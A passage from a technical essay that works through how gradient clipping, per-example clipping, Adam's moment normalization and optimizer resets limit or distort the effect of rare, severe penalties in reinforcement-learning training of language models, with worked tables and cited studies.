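| 4 billion parameters, code | the student after further reinforcement learning | 24 |
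| 4 billion parameters, code | a model with 14 billion parameters | 64 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, mathematics | the student after further reinforcement learning | 56 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, mathematics | a model with 7 billion parameters, trained further on mathematics | 22 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, mathematics | a model with 7 billion parameters | 0 |

Across runs with the same nominal threshold, the share of updates clipped ranged from zero to nearly a third. The effect of clipping can also vary within a run. For the 14-billion-parameter teacher, the figures that Zhao and colleagues report imply a typical gradient length of about 4 in the first 15 updates and a little over 1 in the next 30. Early in that run, clipping would have cut ordinary updates and penalty spikes to the same length, so a spike would have had no more effect than any other update. As ordinary gradients shrink,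 a fixed threshold becomes larger relative to them, and a penalty can have more effect than an ordinary update.

A trainer therefore can't work out the break-even rate from the configuration file alone, and also needs a record of gradient lengths before clipping, from the same stage of the same run. Some systems, such as ZClip, adjust the threshold to recent gradient lengths instead of using a fixed number. The break-even rates here apply only to plain gradient descent, whereas most language-model training passes the clipped gradient to Adam.

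### Clipping each output separately

Norm clipping normally acts once, on the averaged gradient, but some systems clip each training example's gradient before averaging. The best-known case is differentially private training, which aims to guarantee that no single record noticeably changes the finished model. Koloskova and colleagues describe it as limiting each example's gradient to length c, averaging the results and adding random noise.

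Clipping each output's gradient separately prevents a huge penalty from overwhelming the ordinary outputs, because its gradient can be no larger than that of any other example at the limit. It also reduces the penalty's effect far more than clipping the whole batch does. In a batch of 512 with a threshold of 1, one penalty can move the average gradient by up to 1 when the batch is clipped, but by at most 1/512 when each output is clipped.

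The formula for the break-even rate is the same, but it now gives a fraction of transcripts instead of updates. If every ordinary output contributes a gradient of length 1 towards the offence and c is 5, one transcript in six must be penalized to break even. When the software clips the whole batch, only one update in six needs to contain a penalized transcript. With 512 transcripts per batch, that takes about one penalized transcript in 2,800, provided that F is large enough for the spike to reach the threshold after averaging.

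Larger batches do not help either when the software clips each example's gradient before averaging, because averaging preserves the distortion. They reduce it only when the software averages first, since the average then varies less. Koloskova and colleagues accordingly found that their bias term for private training does not shrink with batch size. They also cite an earlier finding that examples from underrepresented classes tend to have longer gradients, so private training affects those classes more. The same would apply to a rarely caught offence.

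Melo, Abate and Gal (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, go further and drop some tokens completely. Their method, CAPO, estimates how far each token's gradient would shift the model's behaviour and the training objective, and leaves out tokens that exceed set limits. The share of tokens it rejected peaked early at about 8% and was under 2% for most of training. With a learning rate five times higher than usual and batches one-twelfth the usual size, GRPO collapsed, while CAPO stayed stable and matched standard GRPO on a mathematics dataset with up to 30 times fewer training outputs.

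Melo and colleagues did not test large penalties, but the selection rule suggests that a mild penalty would pass and a severe enough one would contribute nothing, because a token's estimated effect on the objective grows with the size of its advantage and would eventually exceed the limit. Making a penalty more severe could therefore cancel it altogether under a rule like this, whereas under batch clipping the extra severity just has no effect.

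## Adam: why the size of the penalty hardly matters

Adam divides each parameter's update by a measure of recent gradient sizes, which includes the current gradient. A huge penalty therefore increases both the update against the penalized behavior and the number that divides it. These two effects nearly cancel, so Adam limits the effect of a severe penalty even without clipping.

### The update rule

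Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed storing two running averages for each parameter, the first moment m (of the gradient) and the second moment v (of the squared gradient). When a gradient g arrives at update t, Adam does the following:

1. **First moment:** m ← β1·m + (1 − β1)·g. With the usual β1 of 0.9, the new gradient gets a tenth of the weight.
2. **Second moment:** v ← β2·v + (1 − β2)·g². With the usual β2 of 0.999, the new squared gradient gets a thousandth of the weight.
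3. **Correction for the start of training:** m̂ = m/(1 − β1ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β2ᵗ). Both averages start at zero, and these divisions make up for it.
4. **Step:** θ ← θ + α·m̂/(√v̂ + ε), where α is the learning rate and ε is a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero.

A parameter whose gradient is always +1 has m̂ = 1 and v̂ = 1, so it moves by one learning rate per update. If its gradient is always +1,000, then m̂ is 1,000 and √v̂ is also 1,000, so it still moves by one learning rate. In general, multiplying every gradient by a constant λ multiplies m̂ by λ and v̂ by λ², and the step becomes

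λm̂/(λ√v̂ + ε) = m̂/(√v̂ + ε/λ)

Multiplying all gradients by 1,000 has the same effect on Adam's updates as dividing ε by 1,000, because the factor cancels everywhere except in the ε term. If ε is already negligible, the updates stay practically the same.

Kingma and Ba counted this as an advantage. The learning rate roughly limits how far each parameter can move in one update, and they compared that limit to a trust region, the neighbourhood where the current gradient is a reliable guide. Adam also needs less tuning as a result. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a rule for dividing the learning rate by the length of the gradient, and notes that Adam doesn't need this rule because it is already scale-invariant.

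Under Adam, the average gradient doesn't determine the average update, although the expected-penalty rule assumes it does. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) note this problem in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, which studies graders that make random mistakes. If a mistake reverses the scores of a whole group of outputs with probability p, the expected gradient before ratio clipping is multiplied by 1 − 2p. They warn that the parameter update need not shrink in proportion, because Adam's normalization is nonlinear.

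### A single spike

Scale invariance concerns changes that affect all gradients alike. A penalty spike changes only one. Suppose a parameter has received a steady gradient of +1 towards the offence for a long time, so that m and v are both 1. Then one update brings a gradient of −k, where k is the spike ratio. The averages become

m = 0.9 − 0.1k and v = 0.999 + 0.001k²

and the step is m/√v. For different sizes of spike, in units of the learning rate:

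| Spike ratio k | Plain gradient descent | Adam, β2 = 0.999 | Adam, β2 = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| 100 | −100 | −2.74 | −0.41 |
| 1,000 | −1,000 | −3.13 | −0.44 |
| 10,000 | −10,000 | −3.16 | −0.45 |

A spike of size k = 10 barely reverses the parameter's movement, because m still contains 0.9 from earlier updates. Raising k from 10 to 100 makes the step much larger, but raising it from 100 to 10,000 adds only 15% when β2 is 0.999.

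For very large k, only the terms that contain k matter. The first moment is close to −(1 − β1)k and the square root of the second is close to k√(1 − β2), so k cancels and the size of the step approaches

(1 − β1)/√(1 − β2)

which is 0.1/√0.001 = 3.16 for β2 = 0.999 and 0.1/√0.05 = 0.45 for β2 = 0.95. With the lower β2, even an unlimited penalty moves the parameter less than half as far as an ordinary update does.

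The limit is also lower early in a run. After 200 updates with β2 = 0.999, the correction in line 3 raises the weight of the newest squared gradient from 0.1% to about 0.55%, which lowers the largest possible step at a spike to 1.35 learning rates. After 1,000 updates, the largest possible step is 2.5 learning rates. Reinforcement learning on language models often lasts only hundreds of updates, so in many runs the limit stays well below 3.16.

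Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, derived the same limit for a different event. They were interested in agents whose objective changes abruptly during training, and asked what happens if a steady gradient becomes k times as large and stays there. With ε set to zero, their theorem gives the size of the step t updates after the jump:

[β1ᵗ⁺¹ + k(1 − β1ᵗ⁺¹)] / √[β2ᵗ⁺¹ + k²(1 − β2ᵗ⁺¹)]

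At t = 0, this is the same calculation as in the table, with −k in place of k. The two cases differ from the next update on, because m decays after a single spike, but after a lasting jump it adjusts to the new gradient much sooner than v does. For very large k, the steps after a lasting jump therefore keep growing until the twelfth update, where they reach about 6.6 learning rates, and then slowly return to 1.

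Ellis and colleagues worried about the opposite problem, that these steps are too large. Adam should move each parameter by about one learning rate, and a sudden step three times that size can damage a trained agent. The jumps in gradient size they measured were much smaller than the theorem allows. When PPO agents in the game Craftax moved on to a new batch of data, the gradient norm rose by about 29%. A deliberate penalty with k in the hundreds is much closer to the theorem's extreme case.

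No sequence of gradients can escape such limits. *Generalization error bounds for iterative learning algorithms with bounded updates* (2023) states a bound on Adam's step for any history:

(1 − β1) / [√(1 − β2) · √(1 − β1²/β2)]

which is 7.27 learning rates at the usual settings. The bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a weighted sum of gradients by the square root of a weighted sum of their squares. The first moment is such a sum of gradients and the second moment such a sum of squares. Reaching the bound takes gradients that grow by about 11% at every update, so it would require a long series of escalating penalties.

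In *Continuous-Time Analysis of Adaptive Optimization and Normalization*, Gould and Tanaka (2024) tested a similar bound on a transformer with 30 million parameters. They trained it with 64 different pairs of decay rates and recorded the largest step of any parameter. The steps stayed within the predicted limits. The bound stays constant throughout training if β2 is greater than β1, as it is in common settings. When β2 was too far below β1, steps grew exponentially, as the theory allowed.

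### The spike's later effect

The first moment retains part of the spike, so the penalty keeps pushing after the update in which it arrives. After j further updates, its share of m is (1 − β1)β1ʲk. For a very large spike, the second moment still consists almost entirely of the same penalty, and its square root is close to k√(1 − β2) · β2^(j/2). Dividing one by the other, k cancels again, and the penalty's push in that update is

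[(1 − β1)/√(1 − β2)] · (β1/√β2)ʲ

With β2 = 0.999, the successive pushes are 3.16, 2.85, 2.56 and so on, in units of the learning rate, each about a tenth smaller than the last. Their sum is the first push divided by 1 − β1/√β2, which is 31.8 times the learning rate. With β2 = 0.95, the sum is 5.8 times the learning rate.

| β2 (with β1 = 0.9) | Largest step at a spike | Spike's whole push through m | Largest step for any history |
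|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 3.16 | 31.8 | 7.27 |
| 0.98 | 0.71 | 7.8 | 1.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 5.8 | 1.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 6.2 | 1.00 |

Plesner and colleagues used a β2 of 0.98. In the last row, β2 equals β1, a setting some researchers recommend for reinforcement learning because it prevents steps larger than one learning rate.

These totals are the most that a single penalty can move the parameter through m, and quite modest penalties come close to them. With β2 = 0.999, a spike of 10 moves the parameter by 9.5 learning rates in total, a spike of 100 by 30.3, and a spike of 1,000 by 31.8. With β2 = 0.95, a spike of 10 already moves it by 4.9 learning rates, out of a possible 5.8. The spike also increases v, which slows later learning.

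One spike of 1,000 moves the parameter by 32 learning rates, which a trainer might still find attractive because an ordinary update moves it by only one. But ten spikes of 100, spaced far apart, move it by about 300 learning rates in total. Plain gradient descent would move it equally far in both cases.

### Clipping before Adam

Because norm clipping normally comes before Adam, it reduces the spike before it can enter either average.

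Take a threshold of c = 5 times the ordinary norm, and a spike that has the same proportions across parameters as the ordinary gradient but the opposite sign. Any penalty large enough to reach the threshold arrives at Adam as −5. The averages become

m = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and v = 0.999 + 0.025 = 1.024

so the step is +0.40. In the very update that contains the penalty, the parameter moves towards the offence, at 40% of its usual speed. The following steps are about +0.45, +0.51 and +0.56, so the movement never reverses. The penalty only slows it down. Added up over all later updates, the penalty's push is worth 4.9 learning rates, or about five ordinary steps.

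With β2 = 0.95, the step at the spike is +0.27 and the total push is a little under four learning rates. Penalties of 5 and 5,000,000 give identical results under either setting, because Adam receives the same gradient in both cases.

A steady gradient of +1 is again the worst case. Suppose ordinary gradients have a typical size of 1 but average only +0.1 towards the offence. The second moment is still about 1, so the parameter drifts towards the offence by only 0.1 learning rates per update. The clipped penalty moves it back by nearly five learning rates, cancelling about 49 updates of that drift. As with plain gradient descent, a rare penalty can overcome a weak pull, but making it more severe doesn't help.

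The penalty may also fall on different parameters from the ordinary gradient. If the ordinary gradient is spread evenly over all parameters and the clipped spike falls entirely on 1% of them, each parameter in that 1% receives 50 times its ordinary gradient. Each then steps by −2.19 learning rates at the spike and receives a total push of about 27. A concentrated penalty can therefore change a few parameters considerably even after clipping. The size of that change depends on the threshold and on how the gradient is distributed across parameters, but not on F.

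### Changing the scale of the rewards

A trainer who notices this might adjust the rewards instead of the optimizer, by multiplying all rewards, dividing all rewards until the penalty's gradient falls below the clipping threshold, or multiplying only the penalty. Suppose the penalty produces a gradient of −200, ordinary updates produce +1, the threshold is fixed at 5 and β2 is 0.999. Suppose also that reward processing has not already canceled the scale of the rewards, as group normalization would.

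| Change | Gradients that reach Adam (ordinary, spike) | Step at the spike | Penalty's whole push, in learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | +1, −5 | +0.40 | 4.9 |
| all rewards × 1,000 | +5, −5 | +0.80 | 1.0 |
| all rewards ÷ 40 | +0.025, −5 | −2.98 | 31.4 |
| penalty alone × 1,000 | +1, −5 | +0.40 | 4.9 |
| penalty × 100, then all rewards ÷ 4,000 | +0.00025, −5 | −3.16 | 31.8 |

Scaling up all rewards makes the penalty weaker relative to ordinary updates, because ordinary gradients then exceed the clipping threshold too. Clipping cuts every gradient to the same length, so the penalty has no more effect than one ordinary update.

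Dividing all rewards helps. The spike then falls below the clipping threshold, Adam restores the ordinary gradients to full effect, and the penalty's effect becomes more than six times as large. But this amounts to switching clipping off, since a faulty score of the same size would also go unclipped. Adam also still limits the penalty's effect, which is almost exactly the same in the last row, where the penalty is 100 times as severe. Dividing much further would shrink gradients to the size of ε and slow ordinary learning.

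Multiplying the penalty alone changes nothing once clipping takes effect. Without clipping, it moves the parameter's step along the first table, towards −3.16.

One experiment appears to contradict Adam's scale invariance. Toklu, Liskowski and Srivastava (2020), in *ClipUp*, trained a controller with 16 parameters to land a simulated spacecraft, and multiplied or divided all rewards by 1,000. They used evolutionary search, which tries random variations of the controller and estimates a gradient from their scores. Average final scores over ten runs were:

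| Adam's learning rate | Original rewards | × 1,000 | ÷ 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 198 | 140 | 200 |
| 0.175 | 236 | 212 | 187 |
| 0.2 | 199 | 246 | 112 |

An experiment by Toklu and colleagues is weak evidence against the cancellation, although it shows that scale can matter through other parts of a training system. They concluded that Adam needs a new learning rate for each reward scale, but their results were inconsistent. Multiplying rewards by 1,000 hurt at one learning rate and helped at another. In Adam's equations, scale can matter only through ε, which should be negligible for gradients this large. The reward scale also affected how widely the method searched, through a separate update that did not use Adam, and with only ten runs, some of the differences could be due to chance.

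### Parameters that only penalties reach

The worked examples assume that a parameter regularly receives ordinary gradients. If it receives none, m and v are close to zero when the penalty arrives, and at the usual settings the parameter moves 3.16 learning rates away from the penalised behaviour in one step. Kingma and Ba derived the limit for this case. The parameter then keeps moving in the same direction, for a total of 31.8 learning rates including the first step, and no ordinary gradients pull it back.

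Clipping reduces the penalty's gradient, but Adam scales it back up because the parameter has no larger gradients in its history. Each penalty has less effect when penalties repeat. If one arrives every 200 updates, v still contains 82% of the previous penalty's contribution when the next arrives, and each penalty produces a first step of about 1.35 times the learning rate.

Rare penalties could therefore work well if a model has parameters that affect the offence and little else. Making the penalties larger would still not help, because a penalty of 1 would move such a parameter as far as a penalty of 1,000,000, as long as both gradients are well above ε.

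It is unclear how many such parameters a language model has. Candidates include the input representations of rare tokens and, in models that send each token to only a few of many subnetworks, the subnetworks that handle unusual text. The output layer's rows for rare tokens are weaker candidates, because the usual training objective adjusts the score of every possible next token at every step. Its gradient therefore reaches every row of that layer, including the rows for tokens that almost never occur, as Kyo (2026) points out in *Replaying the Same Gradients at a Different $\varepsilon$*. An offence that uses ordinary words and reasoning would mostly involve parameters that ordinary updates also change.

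### When epsilon is large

The cancellation depends on ε being small compared with √v. If ε is much larger than √v, the denominator is nearly constant and the step is close to αm/ε. *Principled Approximation Methods for Efficient and Scalable Deep Learning* (2025) shows that Adam then behaves like plain gradient descent, in which the step size is proportional to the size of the gradient.

The table gives the step at the spike as a multiple of the ordinary step, for β2 = 0.999 and no clipping. It measures ε in units of the ordinary gradient:

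| ε | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.7 | −3.1 | −3.2 |
| 1 | −4.2 | −6.1 | −6.3 |
| 100 | −8.9 | −76 | −242 |
| 10,000 | −9.1 | −99 | −969 |

An ε equal to the ordinary gradient only doubles the limit. For the step to keep growing with the penalty up to a spike ratio of 1,000, ε has to be hundreds of times the ordinary gradient. Ordinary steps then become hundreds of times smaller, so the trainer has to raise the learning rate to compensate. An ε that large also removes the separate step size for each parameter, which is the main reason to use Adam.

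The same value of ε can be negligible in one run and dominant in another, because gradient sizes vary widely. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model with 456 billion parameters, gives gradient sizes from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵, with most below 10⁻¹⁴. With an ε of 10⁻⁸, a parameter with a steady gradient of 10⁻¹⁴ would move by only a millionth of a learning rate per update. The MiniMax team found that a common training library's default settings, a β2 of 0.999 and an ε of 10⁻⁸, could stop training from converging, so they used a β2 of 0.95 and an ε of 10⁻¹⁵. With these values, Adam normalizes a gradient of 10⁻¹⁴ almost completely, and one huge penalty can move such a parameter by at most about 0.45 learning rates in the update where it occurs.

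Other trainers raise ε. Ellis and colleagues report that 10⁻⁵ is common in reinforcement learning and makes Adam less sensitive to a sudden large gradient after a period of very small ones. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta report that training often diverged with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Raising ε reduced the divergence. They suggest that a very small ε makes Adam take steps of nearly constant size even when the gradient is close to zero and mostly noise.

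Adam's normalization probably had little effect in their mathematics runs. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters, clipped the gradient norm at 1 and set ε to 10⁻⁴. Clipping limited the typical gradient per parameter to at most 1/√(8 × 10⁹), or about 10⁻⁵, which is a tenth of ε. For most parameters, Adam must therefore have acted much like plain gradient descent with momentum. The size of a penalty would have mattered in these runs, but only until the gradient norm reached 1. For instruction following, they used an ε of 10⁻⁸ and a clipping threshold of 0.1. The typical gradient per parameter could then reach about 10⁻⁶, a hundred times ε, so Adam could normalize most gradients.

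Adam can also undo a deliberate reduction in gradient size, as *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) describes. The paper's training objective shrinks some gradients to keep an agent's behaviour varied for longer. On a problem with two parameters, Adam with an ε of 10⁻⁸ scaled the reduced gradients back up and weakened the intended effect. The paper suggests tuning ε and the learning rate together.

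Calculations with a fixed sequence of gradients may predict the effect of ε poorly, however. Kyo trained a small transformer with ε = 10⁻⁸ and followed the output row for a token that occurred four times in the training text. During that run, Kyo computed how far the same gradients would have moved the row with a larger ε. In actual runs with ε = 10⁻⁴, the row moved 8.9 to 11.4 times as far as predicted on the three main random seeds. With ε = 10⁻⁵, it moved a little over three times as far. A larger ε did reduce the movement, but by much less than predicted.

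A plausible explanation is that a row that moves less has more left to learn, so it keeps receiving gradients. Kyo also found that raising ε for all the other parameters changed the row's movement. Although the result covers only one row in one family of small models, it is a reason for caution about the tables for penalty spikes. They accurately describe a single event for given gradients, but over a long run the optimizer's updates change the gradients.

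### Other optimizers that discard size

Switching from Adam to another optimizer may not help, because several alternatives discard gradient size more completely. ClipUp, which Toklu and colleagues proposed, rescales every gradient to the same length before adding it to a running average, so the gradient from a penalty spike counts exactly as much as an ordinary one.

Sign-based optimizers move each parameter by a fixed amount, using only the sign of the gradient or of its running average. Muon, a newer optimizer for large models, averages the gradients of each weight matrix and then replaces the average with a nearby orthogonal matrix, which gives every direction in the update about the same size.

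The size of a rare penalty has some effect if the optimizer averages gradients before taking the sign. No single step can be larger than usual, but a larger spike controls the sign for longer. With a steady gradient of +1 and β1 = 0.9, an opposing spike of 100 reverses the parameter's movement for 22 updates, one of 1,000 for 44 and one of 10,000 for 66, so each tenfold increase adds only 22 updates. Something similar probably happens in Muon, which also averages first. In this example, norm clipping at five times the ordinary gradient removes the effect, because the running average never falls below +0.4 and so never changes sign.

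## After the spike: how long the second moment holds back learning

A penalty's size barely affects how far Adam moves the model away from the offence, but it does raise the second moment, v. Until v decays, every later gradient on the same parameter has less effect, whether it would improve the model, make the offence more likely or apply another penalty. A larger penalty therefore slows learning for longer.

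### The recovery time

Take the same parameter as before, with a steady gradient of +1, a v of 1 and no clipping. A spike of size k arrives, followed by j ordinary updates. Then

v = 1 + (1 − β2)(k² − 1)β2ʲ

The effective learning rate, which is the learning rate divided by √v, is back to half its normal value once v has fallen to 4. Solving for j gives

j = ln[(1 − β2)(k² − 1)/3] / ln(1/β2)

With k = 1,000 and β2 = 0.999, v jumps to 1,001. The effective learning rate falls 32-fold and takes about 5,800 updates to return to half its normal value.

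| Spike ratio k | Fall, β2 = 0.999 | Updates until half speed | Fall, β2 = 0.95 | Updates until half speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05-fold | never below half | 2.4-fold | 10 |
| 100 | 3.3-fold | 1,203 | 22-fold | 100 |
| 1,000 | 32-fold | 5,806 | 224-fold | 190 |
| 10,000 | 316-fold | 10,409 | 2,236-fold | 279 |

A β2 of 0.95 gives the newest squared gradient 50 times as much weight as 0.999 does, so the step size shrinks more after a spike. But v then loses 5% of the excess at every update instead of 0.1%, so the recovery is much faster. Summed over all later updates, the shortfall from a spike of 1,000 equals about 5,600 ordinary updates' worth of learning with β2 = 0.999 and about 185 with β2 = 0.95. Each further tenfold increase in the penalty adds about 4,600 updates to the recovery with β2 = 0.999 and 90 with β2 = 0.95, with no upper limit.

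According to *Autolearn* (2026), developers typically set β₂ to 0.95 for pretraining language models and keep the default of 0.999 for fine-tuning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends 0.95 for reinforcement learning because gradient sizes from 1,000 updates ago mean little once the policy has changed. It suggests 0.99 for very small batches, where 0.95 makes v too noisy. At 0.99, a gradient 1,000 times the usual size cuts the effective learning rate 100-fold, and the rate takes about 800 updates to recover to half its normal value.

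Many reinforcement learning runs would end before the effective learning rate recovered. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained language models with GRPO for 270 steps in their main experiments. If a gradient 1,000 times the usual size arrives at update 100 of a run with 270 updates, and β2 is 0.999, the effective learning rate falls about 100-fold and is still one-sixtieth of normal when the run ends. These figures include Adam's bias correction for the start of training. With β2 = 0.95, the rate ends at about a third of normal.

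Norm clipping prevents most of this slowdown. If clipping first cuts the spike to five times the ordinary gradient, v rises only to 1.024 with β2 = 0.999, and the effective learning rate falls by 1.2%. With β2 = 0.95, v rises to 2.2 and the effective learning rate falls by a third, but it is within 5% of normal after 47 updates. In total, training loses about 12 updates' worth of learning with β2 = 0.999 and 9 with β2 = 0.95.

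Clipping helps less when the penalty's gradient is concentrated in a few parameters. In the earlier example, where a clipped spike affects only 1% of the parameters, each one still receives 50 times its ordinary gradient. With β2 = 0.999, their effective learning rate falls by nearly half. With β2 = 0.95, it falls by a factor of 11 and takes 73 updates to recover to half its ordinary value.

### What the slowdown means for deterrence

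When β2 is 0.999, an unclipped spike of 1,000 pushes the parameter a total of 31.8 learning rates away from the offence. The ordinary gradient pulls it back, at first by only a thirty-second of a learning rate per update, and the parameter reaches its position before the penalty after about 815 updates. With β2 = 0.95, this takes about 138 updates. In both cases, v continues to decay and the pull towards the offence returns to full strength.

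During the recovery, the offence rate rises more slowly than it would have without the penalty. If the spike affected all parameters alike, it slowed everything else the model was learning by the same factor. Apart from the effect of the initial push, the model would then be about as likely to offend at any given level of skill as if there had been no slowdown. A trainer who plots the offence rate against the number of updates may mistake this general slowdown for deterrence.

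The slowdown also weakens later penalties. If a second spike of the same size follows soon after the first, v contains both squared gradients, so √v is up to √2 times as large and the second spike changes the weights by up to √2 times less. The exact factor for a gap of j updates is √(1 + β2ʲ). With β2 = 0.999, it is 1.35 after 200 updates and 1.17 after 1,000. With β2 = 0.95, it falls to 1.17 after only 20.

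Milder penalties lose far more of their effect. When β2 is 0.999, a spike of 10 on its own moves the parameter by a total of 9.5 learning rates, but just after a spike of 1,000, it moves the parameter by only 0.32. If a trainer combines frequent small penalties with an occasional enormous one, the small ones may therefore have little effect for thousands of updates after the enormous one.

The slowdown could help in one case, when the parameters that the spike hits hardest serve the offence and little else. Adam keeps a separate v for each parameter, so the spike slows these parameters the most. A huge penalty would then keep the model from learning the offence through them for a long time, while the rest of the model learned normally, and a larger F would lengthen this period. However, the slowdown only preserves the current behaviour, so it works best for an offence that the model has barely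 begun to learn. If the model already offends often, the slowdown also keeps later penalties from correcting it. The ordinary gradient could also strengthen the offence through parameters that the spike hardly affected.

### Spikes in pretraining and the momentum reset

Gradients this far above their typical size also occur without any penalties. For *SPAM* (2025), Huang, Zhu and colleagues recorded individual gradients during the first 1,000 updates of pretraining for language models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters. They counted a gradient as a spike if it exceeded 50 times its average size, and found spikes up to 1,000 times the typical size. The spikes appeared in every type of layer and coincided with small bumps in the loss. Using a cleaner dataset reduced the number of spikes but did not eliminate them.

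Huang and colleagues simulated a single parameter for 200 updates to show how long a spike distorts Adam's moment estimates. They drew its gradients from a normal distribution with mean 0.1 and variance 0.1, and inserted a gradient of 10 at update 30. The first moment recovered in about 50 updates, but the second was still distorted at update 200. The spike was only about 30 times the typical gradient, yet Adam's formulas give an effective learning rate by then of about 44% of what it would have been without the spike.

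Their remedy is to set both moments to zero every 500 updates and let Adam rebuild them. After each reset, the learning rate rises gradually from a low value over 150 updates, because the new averages are unreliable at first. Their optimizer, SPAM, also trims any gradient larger than about 71 times √v. The table compares perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, for models trained on the same web text:

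| Optimizer | 60 million parameters | 130 million | 350 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 34.09 | 24.91 | 18.77 | 16.13 |
| Adam with norm clipping | 33.33 | 24.88 | 18.51 | 15.22 |
| SPAM | 30.46 | 23.36 | 17.42 | 14.66 |

The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the resets from that of the trimming, but further tests on the 130-million-parameter model suggest that the resets matter. Resetting every 500 updates instead of every 2,500 improved the result, while resetting even more often made it worse. Leaving out the gradual rise in the learning rate clearly hurt the result.

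With resets every 500 updates, a penalty spike can slow learning for at most 500 updates instead of several thousand. But the resets also lower the largest possible step at a spike, because Adam's correction for the start of training applies again after each one. With β2 = 0.999, that step equals the learning rate just after a reset and grows to 1.98 times the learning rate by the next one, compared with 3.16 times in a long run without resets. A penalty that arrives while the learning rate is still rising has even less effect, and with these settings the learning rate is rising during 30% of all updates.

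### The opposite danger: a second moment that is too small

When gradients stay small for a long time, v decays and the effective learning rate rises. The next large gradient is then divided by a small denominator. Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, used this to explain sudden jumps in the loss during pretraining at Meta. Loss spikes were prominent in their model with 546 billion parameters, moderate in the one with 65 billion, and absent in those with 7 and 30 billion.

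Molybog and colleagues propose that spikes arise in the following way. The early layers learn good representations, and their gradients shrink below ε, which was 10⁻⁸. Both moments shrink too, so the parameters in these layers almost stop changing. Because the batches are also very large, successive gradients become nearly identical. The later layers keep changing, and eventually a rare batch produces a gradient above ε in the early layers. Whole layers then take nearly full-sized steps at once, in a direction that does little to reduce the loss. These steps produce still larger gradients, which set off a chain reaction. Most of the spikes in the largest run subsided within about a dozen updates.

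Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, found that v can cause loss spikes without a rare batch, even on the simple loss ½θ². If a step is too long for the curvature of the loss, it overshoots the minimum and lands higher on the other side, where the gradient is larger and the next overshoot is worse. Plain gradient descent on this loss becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds 2. For Adam, the effective learning rate is what matters, and with a β1 of 0.9 the limit is

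2 · (1 + β1)/(1 − β1) = 38

As θ approaches the minimum, its gradient shrinks, then v shrinks too, and the effective learning rate rises until it crosses this limit. A small base learning rate only delays this. In the experiments, loss spikes began at an effective learning rate of about 38 for every base learning rate tested.

The gradients then start to grow, which should raise v and restore stability. But a new squared gradient gets a weight of only 1 − β2, so v keeps falling until the new gradients are large enough to outweigh the earlier ones. In one run with β2 = 0.99, the effective learning rate crossed the limit at update 782, but v did not begin to rise until update 845, and the loss spiked in between. With β1 = 0.6 and β2 = 0.5, v responded almost immediately and the loss only oscillated slightly.

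Bai and colleagues observed the same pattern in neural networks. In a small transformer with about 10 million parameters, trained with β2 = 0.999, the loss spiked seven times. Before each spike, the second moments of several groups of parameters shrank by a factor of 0.999 per update, which happens when new gradients contribute almost nothing. The loss spiked whenever the curvature along the gradient, adjusted for Adam's scaling, stayed above the stability limit for three updates in a row. Lowering β2 to 0.9 reduced the spikes. Lower values of β2 also led to fewer spikes in a 187-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens.

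Lower values of β2 help because v rises faster once gradients grow, although v also decays faster while gradients are small. A lower β2 doesn't always prevent trouble, since all four models that Molybog and colleagues trained used a value of 0.95. The proof by Bai and colleagues covers only a loss with a single parameter and no momentum. Their evidence for larger models is experimental, and measuring curvature in models well beyond 200 million parameters took too much computation.

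Neither group studied penalties, but the same arithmetic applies to them. In policy-gradient training, gradients can become small when nearly all outputs to a prompt earn the same reward, because their advantages are then close to zero. Suppose a parameter receives no gradient for 2,000 updates and then a penalty 10 times the size of its earlier ordinary gradient. With β2 = 0.999, the parameter moves by −2.06 learning rates, compared with −0.10 for the same penalty in the middle of steady training. The step is larger partly because m no longer contains earlier gradients of the opposite sign, and partly because v has decayed. With β2 = 0.95, the step after the same 2,000 updates is only −0.45 learning rates. A mild penalty after a long period without gradients can therefore have a larger immediate effect than a much more severe one during steady training.

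### Resetting the optimizer in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, researchers have considered resets mainly because the training objective changes. *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL* (Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach, 2023) studied Rainbow, an Atari agent that learns to predict future scores. Rainbow computes its training targets with a frozen copy of its own network, which it replaces every 8,000 updates by default. Each replacement changes the objective, but Adam keeps its old averages. The cosine similarity between the first moment and the current gradient averaged 0.389 just before a replacement and −0.002 just after, so the old average's direction was then essentially unrelated to that of the new gradient.

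Asadi and colleagues reset both moments and Adam's update counter at each replacement. This improved the median score over 12 games at every replacement interval they tried except a single update, as well as the mean and median over 55 games. Resetting only the second moment helped considerably, which they attribute to its longer memory, while resetting only the first did little. This supports the concern that an outdated v can hold back learning, although here v was outdated because the objective changed, not because of a spike.

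Ellis and colleagues disagreed about the cause. Their method, Adam-Rel, keeps both moments and resets only the counter t that Adam uses to correct for the start of training. For n updates since the reset, this multiplies every step by

√(1 − β2ⁿ)/(1 − β1ⁿ)

which at the usual settings is 0.32 in the first update and 0.15 in the sixteenth. If the gradient becomes enormously larger right at the reset, the first step is 1 learning rate instead of 3.16. If it doesn't, Adam-Rel acts like a temporary reduction in the learning rate.

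They compared the methods on DQN, the simpler Atari agent from which Rainbow descends, using ten games and a separately tuned learning rate for each method. The scores are percentages of human performance:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Adam-Rel (counter reset only) | 65.7% |
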